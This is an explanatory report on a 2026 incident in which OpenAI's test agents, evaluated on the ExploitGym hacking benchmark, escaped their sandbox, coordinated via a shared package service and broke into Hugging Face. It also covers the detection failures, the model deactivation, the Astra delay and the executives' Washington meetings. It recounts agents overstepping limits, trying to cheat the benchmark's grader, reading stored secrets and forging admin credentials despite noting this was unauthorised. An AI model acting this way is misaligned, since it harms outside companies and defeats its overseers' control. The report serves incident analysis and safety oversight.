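# Sam Altman's and Jensen Huang's Washington meetings after OpenAI's agent breach, July 2026

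## Who met whom in Washington in late July 2026, and why then?

In the last week of July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Washington for separate talks with senators and Trump administration officials. Huang came on Tuesday 28 July, mainly to defend AI models that anyone can download. Altman was on Capitol Hill the next day, mainly to discuss the models OpenAI planned to release next. The visits followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that AI systems it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. They also came just before a 1 August deadline for federal agencies to design a process, voluntary for companies, for examining powerful new models before their release.

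### The people and the companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT family of models behind it. Altman, one of its founders, visits Washington at least once a quarter, OpenAI staff said in June (Claims Journal, 2026). Nvidia, which Huang co-founded, designs the chips that run most large AI models, including those of OpenAI and its rivals. Hugging Face is a smaller company, but it is important to the field because so many developers store their AI code on its platform and collaborate on it there.

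Only one Senate office expected both Altman and Huang, that of Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Huang certainly met Warner, who spoke to the press about their conversation afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Huang also visited Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a person familiar with the matter. Nvidia would not comment on the Lutnick meeting.

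Altman's list of meetings is longer and less certain. Rozen (2026), citing the senators' spokespeople, reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* that he met Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, on 29 July. Warner's office described its meeting with Altman as still to come. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) adds Jon Husted, the other Ohio senator. The same article mentions a reported plan by Nvidia and OpenAI to invest in a very large data centre in southern Ohio, which gives the state its own stake in the meetings.

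A person familiar with the plans told Semafor that Altman would meet Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. CNBC reported that he was likely to meet Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026) shows that he went to the White House that week but does not specify whom he saw there.

### The terms

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called *model weights*, that training sets. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone may download, run and modify.

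The difference matters to a government that wants some say over AI. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Anthropic switched both off for a time. It could do so because it had never released the weights. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once strangers have copied it. Politicians and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source," as Warner did after meeting Huang. Strictly speaking, open-source software gives the user more of the underlying code than a file of weights does.

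A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by autumn.

An *AI agent* is an AI model set up to pursue a task by taking actions, such as running code, over many steps. A chatbot asked about computer security only produces text, but an agent using the same model can try an attack, read the error message and try another. Developers therefore test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox when the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

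### What the vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee can do

The committee oversees intelligence agencies and does not supervise AI companies. Under the resolution that defines its jurisdiction, the U.S. Senate refers to it all legislation and other matters concerning the Director of National Intelligence, the Central Intelligence Agency and the intelligence activities of every other department. Its members have reason to care about an AI system that can break into computers, and about how close China is to building a better one, but a bill to license AI models would not ordinarily start there. Bills on chip exports, the subject on which Congress has pressed Nvidia hardest, go to the Banking Committee.

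On most Senate committees the senior member of the minority party is called the "ranking member", but the Intelligence Committee has a vice-chair instead. The *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), published in the Congressional Record, lets the vice-chair preside when the chairman is away, rather than the next majority senator. How much Warner, the vice-chair, could have done without Republican help depends on the power in question.

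The chairman calls the committee's meetings and hearings, but any five members can request a special meeting in writing and call it themselves if the chairman has not done so within seven days. The Democratic side of the committee has more than five members, so Warner could have forced a meeting on OpenAI's breach. He could not have decided its outcome, because the committee acts by majority vote.

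*Investigations.* At least five members must ask the chairman or the vice-chair to authorise an investigation. The rule therefore appears to let the minority open an inquiry with Warner's signature, although the inquiry may not get far without the next power.

A subpoena is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The vice-chair may issue one only if a majority of the committee authorises it. If a witness defies it, a majority must agree again before the committee can ask the full Senate to enforce the subpoena or cite the witness for contempt. The vice-chair can direct a witness to testify under oath on his own authority, but that power doesn't let him compel anyone to appear.

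On classified briefings, the vice-chair is nearly the chairman's equal. Every member has access at all times to all papers the committee receives. A classified briefing for the whole committee is a closed meeting, so the rules on calling meetings apply, and outsiders may attend only if they have a security clearance and a need to know. The chairman and vice-chair must generally both approve the release of classified or sensitive committee material to people outside government, and publishing classified material requires a further Senate procedure. Warner and the chairman can therefore each block a release the other wants.

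Warner needed four colleagues to force a meeting and at least some Republican votes to compel Altman or Huang to attend it, but he could invite them to his office without anyone's permission.

### A private meeting and sworn testimony

He did this without using the committee's formal procedures, since any senator may invite anyone. The guest may decline, or come and talk about something else, and there is no oath or published transcript. The senator also benefits, because he can tell reporters what he made of the meeting, which he could not do after a classified session. As a result, almost everything public about the conversations of 28 and 29 July comes from the people who took part or their spokespeople, all of whom had an interest in how the conversations were portrayed.

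Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had invited Huang to appear before the committee in public in June, and he had not agreed. On the day of his visit, her office said in a statement, "He can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public?" The complaint was fair, but as a member of the minority, Warren could only invite him to appear.

Huang did face formal questioning in December, over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia's board had by then reinstated him after a period out of the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*, described the first session, on 1 December, with the leaders of two House committees. It was also closed to the public, but it was still formal, because Huang was under oath and a transcript was due about a day later.

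Two days later, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the senators' questions. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by announcing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document related to the matter. Warner had no comparable power over either of his guests in July.

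### From the executive order to the deadline

- 2 June: President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security. Officials have 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models.
- 3 June: Altman is in Washington, on a trip that he had planned before the signing, according to Quartz (2026).
- 25 June: Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports the request that gives the article its title. The model is GPT-5.6.
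- 9 July: GPT-5.6 goes on general release after weeks of talks with Lutnick and Bessent, which Altman describes in an interview that Fortune (2026) relays.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the intrusion into Hugging Face, which took place earlier that month. On the same day it announces Altman's trip.
- 27 July: The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI puts the weights of its model Kimi K3 online. Warner's office confirms that he will see Huang and Altman.
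- 28 July: Huang meets Warner, Schiff and reportedly Lutnick. Main subject: open-weight models.
- 29 July: Altman meets Warnock, Moreno and reportedly Husted. Main subject: OpenAI's upcoming models.
- 30 July: Altman is due at the White House to discuss those models and the voluntary tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet Trump officials after Rogue AI agent incident* (2026).
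- 1 August: Deadline for the review process.

The breach may well have been on Senator Warner's mind, but it explains little about why Altman and Huang were in Washington. Some early coverage suggested that a worried senator had called in the industry because of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, wrote of "the meeting" in the singular and took the breach to be the reason for the invitation, although Warner's spokesperson would not give an agenda.

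Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, announced Altman's trip at a briefing on 21 July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) discusses new models, the coming review process and competition with China, but does not mention the breach. OpenAI disclosed the breach that same day, so it may already have expected to spend part of the week explaining itself. But it had reason enough for the trip without the breach. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners only, and it had made significant changes to the models at the government's request. Anthropic had fared worse. No statute required either company to get approval, but both had found that in practice they needed some form of it. With another family of models nearly ready and the rules for reviewing them due within days, a chief executive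 would want to see the officials writing those rules. OpenAI had already commented on a draft, together with Anthropic and Google.

Huang's timing had more to do with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had appeared in mid-July, performed about as well as the leading American models and set off a fall in technology shares. As Moonshot prepared to release the model's weights, American companies began to worry that the government would respond by restricting open-weight models in general. On 24 July Huang used the first post on a new personal X account to share an open letter against such restrictions, and Nvidia published a second letter on 27 July, the day the weights became available. He was in Warner's office the next day. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) describes the visit as an attempt to calm lawmakers and officials about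 open models and Chinese competition.

The 1 August deadline was the only factor relevant to both visits. Lutnick's Commerce Department was finalising the review process when Huang reportedly visited him, and Lutnick was also on the list of people Altman was due to meet. Other executives had noticed the deadline too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been due in Washington the week before to lobby for an independent body to vet AI models, an idea similar to one Bessent had helped develop inside the administration.

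## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face, and who noticed?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet, broke into the live systems that Hugging Face's customers use, and copied private code and data. They were looking for help with the test, and nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face found the intruder and shut it out without knowing whose it was. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

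### The test

To attack a computer through a flaw in a program, somebody has to work out how to use the flaw to make the computer do what its owner would forbid. Security researchers call this step exploitation, and it is hard even for them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do it, using 898 problems based on flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

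For each problem, the agent gets the flawed software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must submit a secret string, called the flag, that it should be able to read only by running code without permission. In a step that proved important in July, a second AI agent then checks the record to confirm that the first one used the intended flaw and not an easier way in.

Academics at four institutions designed the test, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave them feedback and access to models. The test was hard when it came out in May. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 problems within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. No other model solved more than 54.

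OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure, without the test's maintainers, and with reduced safeguards. Normally, its released models refuse some hacking requests, and filters block high-risk activity. With those safeguards in place, a low score might only mean that the model had refused the task. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards before a release. This is normal practice, and Wang and colleagues also disabled safeguards for their main experiments. But reducing safeguards leaves the sandbox as almost the only barrier keeping a capable hacking agent from other people's computers.

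After the breach, OpenAI measured the effect of the missing safeguards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about other tests that developers run without those safeguards.

Two models took part in the intrusion. An unnamed prototype, here called the *internal research model*, carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The company never meant to release it and deactivated it after the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available during the attack, played a smaller part. Its agents, running without the public version's safeguards, repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data.

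### What the agents were looking for

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face came to the same view from its own logs. The company said that, from the agent's point of view, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat (Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

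OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that most of the agents were after the marking scheme more than the answer sheet, so "They wanted the answers" is a fair but imprecise summary.

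Many of these agents were working on impossible problems, because ExploitGym had mistakenly included some program flaws that don't allow an attack. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the problems. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second check to catch them. They went into Hugging Face largely to find out how that check worked.

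OpenAI had never switched it on. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR found that the agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it because they expected the research to help the group. In the written reasoning that OpenAI and METR published, one agent noted, "This is arguably unauthorized", and agents like it carried on. A few refused to join in. Before OpenAI and METR released that reasoning, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, had suggested that the models may not have thought of the attack even as cheating. There is also some evidence of caution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it asked only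 for a simulation.

### The intrusion by date

The agents got out of the sandbox through a flaw in the service that supplied it with software packages. OpenAI says they first accessed the internet on 8 July. On the same day, agents that should have been working in isolation found a message board where they could communicate with each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them had used the board by 13 July, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

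On 9 July the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

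Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways into Hugging Face |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into production and spreading |
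| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying material out, until the cut-off |

Hugging Face caused only part of the drop after 11 July. A large share of the agents' test runs ended at about the start of 12 July, including those of the agents that had been coordinating the attack. METR could not find out why they ended.

Published accounts differ on when the intrusion began, mostly because some include the agents' earlier activity on other people's systems. Hugging Face's log starts on 9 July, when the agents were still working on those systems. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf gave 11 July as the start, according to Security Affairs' *Reuters*, which is the right date for Hugging Face's own systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four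 and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

### How far they got

The number of machines affected is a better guide to the attack's scale than the figure of 17,600 actions, which covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, most of which failed. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI counted 41 production "workers" (servers that process the datasets users upload) on which its agents had run their own code. The agents had full control of at least one production machine, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

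The only Hugging Face customer content that the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face at first described the datasets as answer keys but later softened that description.

The agents' access went beyond those five datasets. They read an internal database and gained access that let them change some of Hugging Face's source code, which is alarming because so many developers install the company's software. Hugging Face checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes.

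The attack had other victims, and by 28 July OpenAI had identified four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. The press focused mainly on Modal, and some of the early coverage was unfair to it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, explained in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* that a customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents exploited that application and never breached Modal's own platform. Hugging Face amended its report to make this clear.

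### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a combination of alerts flagged the break-in. In its later report, the company acknowledged that several of its systems had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had put them together in time because the alerts did not carry enough urgency, which left the agents most of a weekend to operate. One of the first repairs Hugging Face announced was to make serious alerts reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

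Hugging Face staff first used leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, to investigate what the intruder had done. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and had counted over 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was used. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It does not seem to have considered that the attack came from a leading developer's own test. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, and Reuters, in reporting carried by CTech, named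 the FBI.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity around the service that supplied software packages. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and the alert did not concern Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times the agents read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), some of them credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

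The two companies discovered on 20 July, partly by luck, that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind, and wrote to ask Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found OpenAI's name in a server address during its own investigation. The programmer Simon Willison called this exchange his favourite detail in his reconstruction of events, which he based on a talk by OpenAI staff (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

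OpenAI's security team caught the company's agents attacking OpenAI itself, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems. The team needed Hugging Face's reply to see that the two attacks were connected. But OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the break-in at Hugging Face and then added, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," which a reader would naturally take to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

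The sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" covers everything the agents did, and the next paragraph credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on its own systems. Still, the order of events matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a developer to monitor its own tests. Without Hugging Face's disclosure and reply, OpenAI would have had some stolen credentials and no obvious explanation for them.

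### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble to realise something was wrong. Reuters reported in July that it had taken at least a week.

During a training run on 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which needed files from the internet that the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the package service, but discovered that it could store a file there. A few days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and other agents began to answer. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around then, but the people who would later handle the security incident did not learn what these meant.

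On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The staff on call decided that the run did not need to stop.

The agents used the package service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, a public holiday. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the flaw they had found. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got back on the internet the next day by another route.

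The outage was the best chance to prevent what followed, because OpenAI had already stopped and was examining the problem. It treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. It was more worrying that agents in separate tests kept finding each other and sharing what they learned, so if one hole was closed, they would just look for another. One team had seen this in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI states that its significance was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. Poor communication inside the company seems to have contributed to the failure at least as much as technology did.

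OpenAI also uses software on many of its training runs to monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not apply this software to these tests. The company has since estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system during the investigation with this incident in mind. But it is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing.

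OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the breach on 26 August. It conceded in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the blog post that they "should have".

### June or July?

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, not in June as some accounts say. Even by the broadest definition, the attack began no earlier than 8 July, when the agents regained access to the internet. The June events, including the alert of 27 June, were precursors inside OpenAI, where agents had taken over an internal service.

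The mistake is understandable, because someone skimming the sources could conclude that the hack began in June. Neither company had given exact dates by 24 July (Fortune, 2026), and Hugging Face supplied them on 27 July. Then, in August, OpenAI described months of earlier misbehaviour, and METR published an investigation whose official period starts on 26 June, although nearly everything it examined dates from 7 July or later. Even careful reports can be off by a day or two, such as Fortune's (2026) statement that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July.

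On 26 May, agents in a different research project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

Another incident added to the confusion. On 20 July, one day before it acknowledged responsibility for the breach, OpenAI described how a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) correctly treats the two incidents as separate.

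When Altman went to Capitol Hill on 29 July, the public record consisted of OpenAI's first statement, a few bullet points it had added the day before, and Hugging Face's timeline. The activity in May and the outage in July became public on 5 August, when OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The decision to let the test continue after the June alert became public three weeks later. Unless Altman raised these three matters in private, the senators who met him could not have known to ask about them.

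## What did OpenAI deactivate, and what stayed in use?

OpenAI deactivated the internal research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had a smaller role in the attack. It also held back its next major model, Astra, partly because of the breach and partly because tests in August suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

### What each model did

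The internal research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a few OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI trained it during the weeks when agents could already reach one another and the internet through the package service. This timing may help explain why its agents set up a new message board so soon after the hacking tests resumed in July. METR estimates that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

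Their actions differed even more than those shares do. Agents running the research model carried out the main series of break-ins, which reached as far as Hugging Face's internal messaging. OpenAI lists only a handful of actions there by Sol's agents. One tested exposed login credentials and created a repository. Another ran code on a server using a method other agents had already used, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Two more read rows from private datasets, and one of them posted its rows publicly.

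Sol's part still matters because customers were using it. According to METR, the agents in the test ran the publicly deployed model without its filters, not a special version trained to obey any request. So OpenAI could not blame the whole episode on an unusual prototype, even if it locked one away.

### Did GPT-5.6 Sol stay on sale?

Sol stayed in use, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI said in August that the incident had not affected the availability of its products. METR's report of 26 August described Sol as publicly deployed, and Astra was still being compared with Sol on 1 September, when Forlini (2026) reported on Astra's coming release in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Withdrawing OpenAI's best public model would have been big news, and there is no sign that this happened.

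The decision to keep selling it depended on the safeguards that the test had removed. Besides filters and standing instructions, OpenAI offers "auto-review" for its coding tool, Codex. Before Codex takes any action that needs special permission, a second model checks it. OpenAI tried auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The company believes the safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

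This is a reasonable case for leaving Sol on sale. METR did not test the filters but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Still, the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself, already knowing what the attack looked like. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers but does not require it, so some presumably work without it.

### The shutdown, step by step

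OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July. The rest took ten days:

- 20 July: OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all. At first it also denies every job in that research environment access to outside networks.
- 23 July: By this date staff have reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and OpenAI has locked down the weights.
- 25 July: OpenAI halts all training and running of the research model and of models derived from it.
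- 28 July: OpenAI announces that it has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype.
- 29 July: OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found still running with little traffic.

OpenAI does not explain what it still had to halt on 25 July if work with the whole family had stopped two days earlier. It was most likely the derived models.

The discovery on 29 July, the day Altman was on Capitol Hill, is more awkward for OpenAI, which had spent more than a week shutting down this family of models and still did not have a complete list of what was running. The previous day's announcement remained true, because it concerned the prototype and the model found on 29 July was a related one. In August the company wrote that it was developing tools to find and halt tests anywhere in the company by the type of agent or task involved.

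### Deactivated, encrypted and restricted

None of these words means "deleted". The weights still exist.

*Deactivated* means OpenAI stopped running the model. It no longer answers questions or powers agents, but deactivation alone would not prevent someone with the model's file from starting it again.

*Encrypted* means that OpenAI scrambled the weights so they can't be used without a secret key. It moved the family's weights into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the keys. OpenAI gave no reason for changing them, but its agents had read hundreds of its stored secrets on 19 July, so it had good reason not to rely on old keys.

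*Restricted* refers to who may use the model, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could not query it. That makes a repeat less likely but prevents anyone from testing why the model behaved as it did. Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's researchers out permanently. One suspected that the company was protecting trade secrets, but nobody offered evidence.

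In its August blog post, OpenAI described "quarantining" the weights, which is a better description than "deactivated" because a quarantine can end. To switch a model back on, OpenAI requires each job to run in a restricted environment, with limits on network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. OpenAI did not rule out the research model's return, but it set no date and named no outside body that would have to agree. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to restart.

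### How OpenAI's description changed

On 21 July OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Axios repeated "pre-release" the same day. A week later OpenAI added a note to its statement saying the second model was an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". It left the original wording further down, though most readers would take "pre-release" to mean that a release was coming.

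This may have been careless drafting, since any unreleased model is loosely "pre-release". But the correction was convenient for OpenAI because it separated the breach from the upcoming models Altman was about to discuss in Washington. Outsiders cannot easily check it. METR relayed OpenAI's statement that the model was not meant for production, and OpenAI cut some details about the model's training and use from METR's published report. METR's terms also excluded the question of whether the prototype might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models.

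The same 28 July note contained a broader assurance: "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." Nothing published since contradicts it, but it leaves out Sol, which was already on the market, and covers only the attack on Hugging Face.

The second limit mattered because another internal model, from the same family as Astra, took part in separate activity on 19 July, this time against OpenAI itself. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report of 26 August. Agents running that model found a signing key and some forgery code that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to create a new administrator credential for themselves, which the service accepted.

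OpenAI stresses that this was not Astra. The two models had different *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, and OpenAI did not intend to release the relative. The distinction is fair, but it is more reassuring about Astra's behaviour than about its abilities, which a close relative is likely to share. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". Readers could not have told from this that a relative had broken into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI may not yet have traced that activity to the model, but if it had, a sentence about it would have given readers a much fuller picture.

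### Why Astra was late

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. Every earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed below the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

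On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official had confirmed that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

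The breach had already slowed work on Astra. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped *reinforcement learning* on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and Astra's possible hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. On 26 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

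OpenAI was less direct with reporters. It told them on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but conceded that the breach had underlined their urgency. Some of the work was probably under way before July, but OpenAI's own account of the pause begins with the breach. The Astra finding gave OpenAI a separate reason to pause, because the company had committed in the framework to pausing development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards.

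By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach that level. During testing the model had found two previously unknown flaws and combined them in one attack. OpenAI therefore reserved its strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. It warned other customers that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". Altman acknowledged at the launch that it "took us a while to get it out", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI had not previously announced a release date, so the length of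 any delay is hard to determine. The release came less than four weeks after the slowdown was announced.

In a separate, later delay, OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

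### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August report sets out changes to containment, monitoring, training and the handling of incidents. Several were unfinished when the company published it.

OpenAI wants to ensure that breaching one barrier is no longer enough to reach the internet. Risky code must run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of servers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services like the one the agents escaped through, and using its own models to look for weaknesses in the new setup.

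The monitoring plan is a bigger change. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it covers all tool use in OpenAI's research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

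OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. The new rule puts the burden on staff to show that an alert is false, so if the alert of 27 June had counted as serious, those on call could not have let the test continue. People still make the decision, and OpenAI was only working towards automatic shutdown.

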